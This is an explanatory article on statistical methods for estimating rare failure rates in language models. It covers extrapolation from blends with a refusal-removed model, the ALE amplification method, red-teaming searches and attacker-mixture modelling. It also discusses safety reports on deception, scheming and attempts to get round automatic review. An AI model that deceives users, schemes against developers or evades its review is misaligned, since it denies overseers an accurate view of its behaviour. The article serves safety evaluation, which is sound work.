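Developers often have a less safe version of their model from before its safety training. Pernice and Aranguri (2026), in *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts*, blended the word scores of Qwen 3 4B with those of a copy altered to no longer refuse requests. They found that the logarithm of the rate at which the blends complied with a harmful request changed nearly linearly with the original model's share. Extending that line gives an estimate of the original model's own compliance rate.

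They then used the estimates to separate requests that the original model would answer at least once in 100,000 attempts from those it would not. This took up to 30 times fewer runs than plain sampling needed to perform equally well. The test measures how well the method ranks requests, and a method can rank them correctly while getting every rate wrong.

A reader's comment on the article describes a simple case where the method would fail. Suppose the original model calls a user a "buffoon" once in 100,000 conversations and a "numbskull" once in a million, while the less safe version says only "numbskull". As the blend moves towards the less safe version, only "numbskull" becomes more common. Extending the line back to the original model therefore gives an estimate of one insult in a million conversations, when the true rate is 11 in a million.

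Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, developed the idea further. In their main example, Qwen3-8B must write a line of code that compares a secret token with a user-supplied one. A plain equality test is a security flaw because the time it takes can leak information about the secret. They fine-tuned the model to use a safe comparison instead.

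Before and after fine-tuning, 2,000 runs of each model typically produced no failures. By the rule of three, this shows only that each failure rate is below 0.15%, so it gives no evidence that the fine-tuning helped. Direct counts showed a lower rate after fine-tuning, but only with a few hundred thousand runs.

ALE gets its estimate from far fewer judged runs:

1. *Amplify.* For every possible next word, calculate how much the fine-tuning changed its log probability. Then reverse that change, and go on in the same direction past the original model until failures become common. A number α measures the distance, with −1 for the fine-tuned model and 0 for the original.
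2. *Locate.* Choose a value of α at which failures are common but the logarithm of the failure rate still rises in a straight line. ALE finds it by measuring how far the amplified model's output has moved from the original's, so nobody has to judge any answers at this stage.
3. *Estimate.* Sample about 1,000 answers at that point and judge them. For each failure, calculate how quickly its log probability changes with α. The average over the failures estimates the slope of the log failure rate, so a single batch gives both the rate and the slope needed to extrapolate back.

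In the example, 124 of 1,024 answers failed at α = 4.5, a rate of 12%. Suppose, for illustration, that the slope was 1.5. Going back 4.5 units to the original model multiplies the rate by exp(−6.75), giving 1.4 in 10,000. Going back one more unit to the fine-tuned model gives 3.2 in 100,000, so fine-tuning would have made the failure about 4.5 times rarer.

Reichherzer and colleagues compared ALE with direct counts for 41 combinations of model and task, and 37 of the estimates were within a factor of three of the direct count. The lowest rates were a few in 100,000. They also reweighted the same batches by importance sampling. The table shows five of the harder cases, in which the model had to write a whole function. The middle columns give the estimate divided by the direct count, so 1 is an exact match.

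| Direct count | Extrapolation | Reweighting | Directly counted failures whose code also appeared in the amplified batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 in 10,000 (21 failures) | 1.31 | 0.013 | 0% |
| 1.0 in 10,000 (5 failures) | 0.86 | 11 | 0% |
| 0.8 in 10,000 (8 failures) | 0.12 | 0.041 | 12% |
| 1.9 in 10,000 (29 failures) | 1.88 | 1.08 | 97% |
| 39 in 10,000 (20 failures) | 5.03 | 1.32 | 90% |

Reweighting works well when the amplified model fails in the same ways as the original, but can be wrong by a factor of nearly 80 when it does not. Extrapolation depends less on this similarity, but it can be wrong if the trend stops being linear. A tester would not know which situation applied, because the last column requires the direct counts that ALE is meant to replace. A large disagreement between the two estimates would at least suggest that one of them is wrong.

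In the rows with 5 and 8 failures, all the programs counted directly as failures loaded their data safely but did not handle an error message as the benchmark required. The benchmark counted these programs as insecure, so ALE was estimating how often the model failed a particular test, which was not the same as how often it wrote dangerous code.

All the evidence comes from one model with 8 billion parameters, using fixed prompts and short pieces of code. These amplification methods all need access to a model's internals or its full word probabilities. Developers have that access to their own models, but outside testers usually don't unless the weights are public.

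### Zeros in published safety reports

Laboratories still mostly measure rare failures by direct counting, according to Reichherzer and colleagues, who give three examples. For its 2024 report on o1, OpenAI ran an automatic deception detector on the model's answers to 100,000 synthetic prompts, and it flagged 0.17% of the answers. A 2025 study by Schoen and colleagues, on training models not to scheme against their developers, found no misgrading by the trained version of o4-mini in 2,800 runs. OpenAI's September 2026 report on GPT-6 Astra gives a share of 0.0% and states that the model made no attempt to get round its automatic review.

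The o1 figure is based on about 170 flagged answers, so chance alone would change it by only about 8%. But it measures how often a detector flagged answers to synthetic prompts. The rate at which o1 actually deceives real users could be higher or lower, and testing more synthetic prompts would not show which.

Zero failures in 2,800 runs puts an upper limit of about 0.11%, or one in 930, on the failure rate if the runs were independent. That limit would allow about 1,000 failures a day in a system with a million similar daily runs. An observed failure rate reported as 0.0% could be anything below 0.05%, or one in 2,000, unless the report states that the count was exactly zero. Even then, the upper limit on the true rate depends on the number of samples. Such results are good evidence that failures are uncommon, and a developer can reasonably use them to rule out a model that misbehaves in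 1% of runs. They cannot show that one model is safer than another if both had zero failures.

### Sampling traffic or searching for failures

A developer who wants to know how often a model will fail in ordinary use should sample queries that resemble that use. Logs of earlier models and small trial releases are the best source, since they include phrasings and tasks that test writers would not think of. Jones and colleagues also suggest continuing to measure elicitation probabilities after release. A rise in the highest of these probabilities would then warn the developer before the first bad answer appears, and each new batch of queries would improve the forecast.

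Traffic samples contain few attackers. If one user in 100,000 is trying to misuse the model, a random sample of 10,000 users has a 90% chance of including none of them. The sample may give an accurate average but no information about the users who matter most for serious misuse.

Red-teaming, in which people or other models deliberately try to make a system misbehave, can find in an afternoon a weakness that would not appear in millions of ordinary conversations. Jones and colleagues warn that such searches can overstate or understate the risk. An optimiser may find a failure on an input so strange that no user will ever send it. It may also miss failures because it stops at a poor solution or searches the wrong kind of input. For instance, a red team that tries only short, hostile prompts could miss a fault that appears regularly in long, friendly conversations.

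Angell and colleagues point out that automated searches often sample only one answer to each prompt, so they can discard a prompt that would have produced a harmful answer on a later attempt. An attacker who can send a prompt 30,000 times has a 95% chance of getting a harmful answer that appears once in 10,000 attempts. If a system allows unlimited retries, testers should therefore estimate how often each prompt produces a harmful answer instead of recording one pass or fail.

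Forecasts from random samples can also help direct a search. Jones and colleagues considered a red team that could use either a cheap model to write many test prompts or an expensive one to write fewer. Forecasts from a small trial of each picked the better option 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always choosing the option that was better more often. When the two options' results differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time.

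To turn a red team's success rate into a failure rate for deployment, a developer needs to know what fraction of users are attackers. *SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) treats the users as a mixture in which a fraction η are attackers. The overall failure rate is then η times the attackers' rate plus (1 − η) times everyone else's. Suppose attacks succeed 20% of the time and ordinary queries fail once in 10 million. If one query in 1,000 is an attack, the overall rate is 2 in 10,000 and practically every failure comes from an attacker. If one query in 10 million is an attack, ordinary users cause five times as many failures as attackers.

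The method estimates the combined rate by multilevel splitting, using the internal activations of a safety classifier to score how close a conversation is to a failure. It matched reference values to within 2.6% on average when at least one query in 1,000 was an attack, but the reference values were uncertain by about 28%. The method also needs labelled examples from the target population to correct its scores, so the result supports the approach for populations that resemble the labelled one. An attack that appears after release can change both the fraction of attackers and their success rate, so a developer would have to measure both again.
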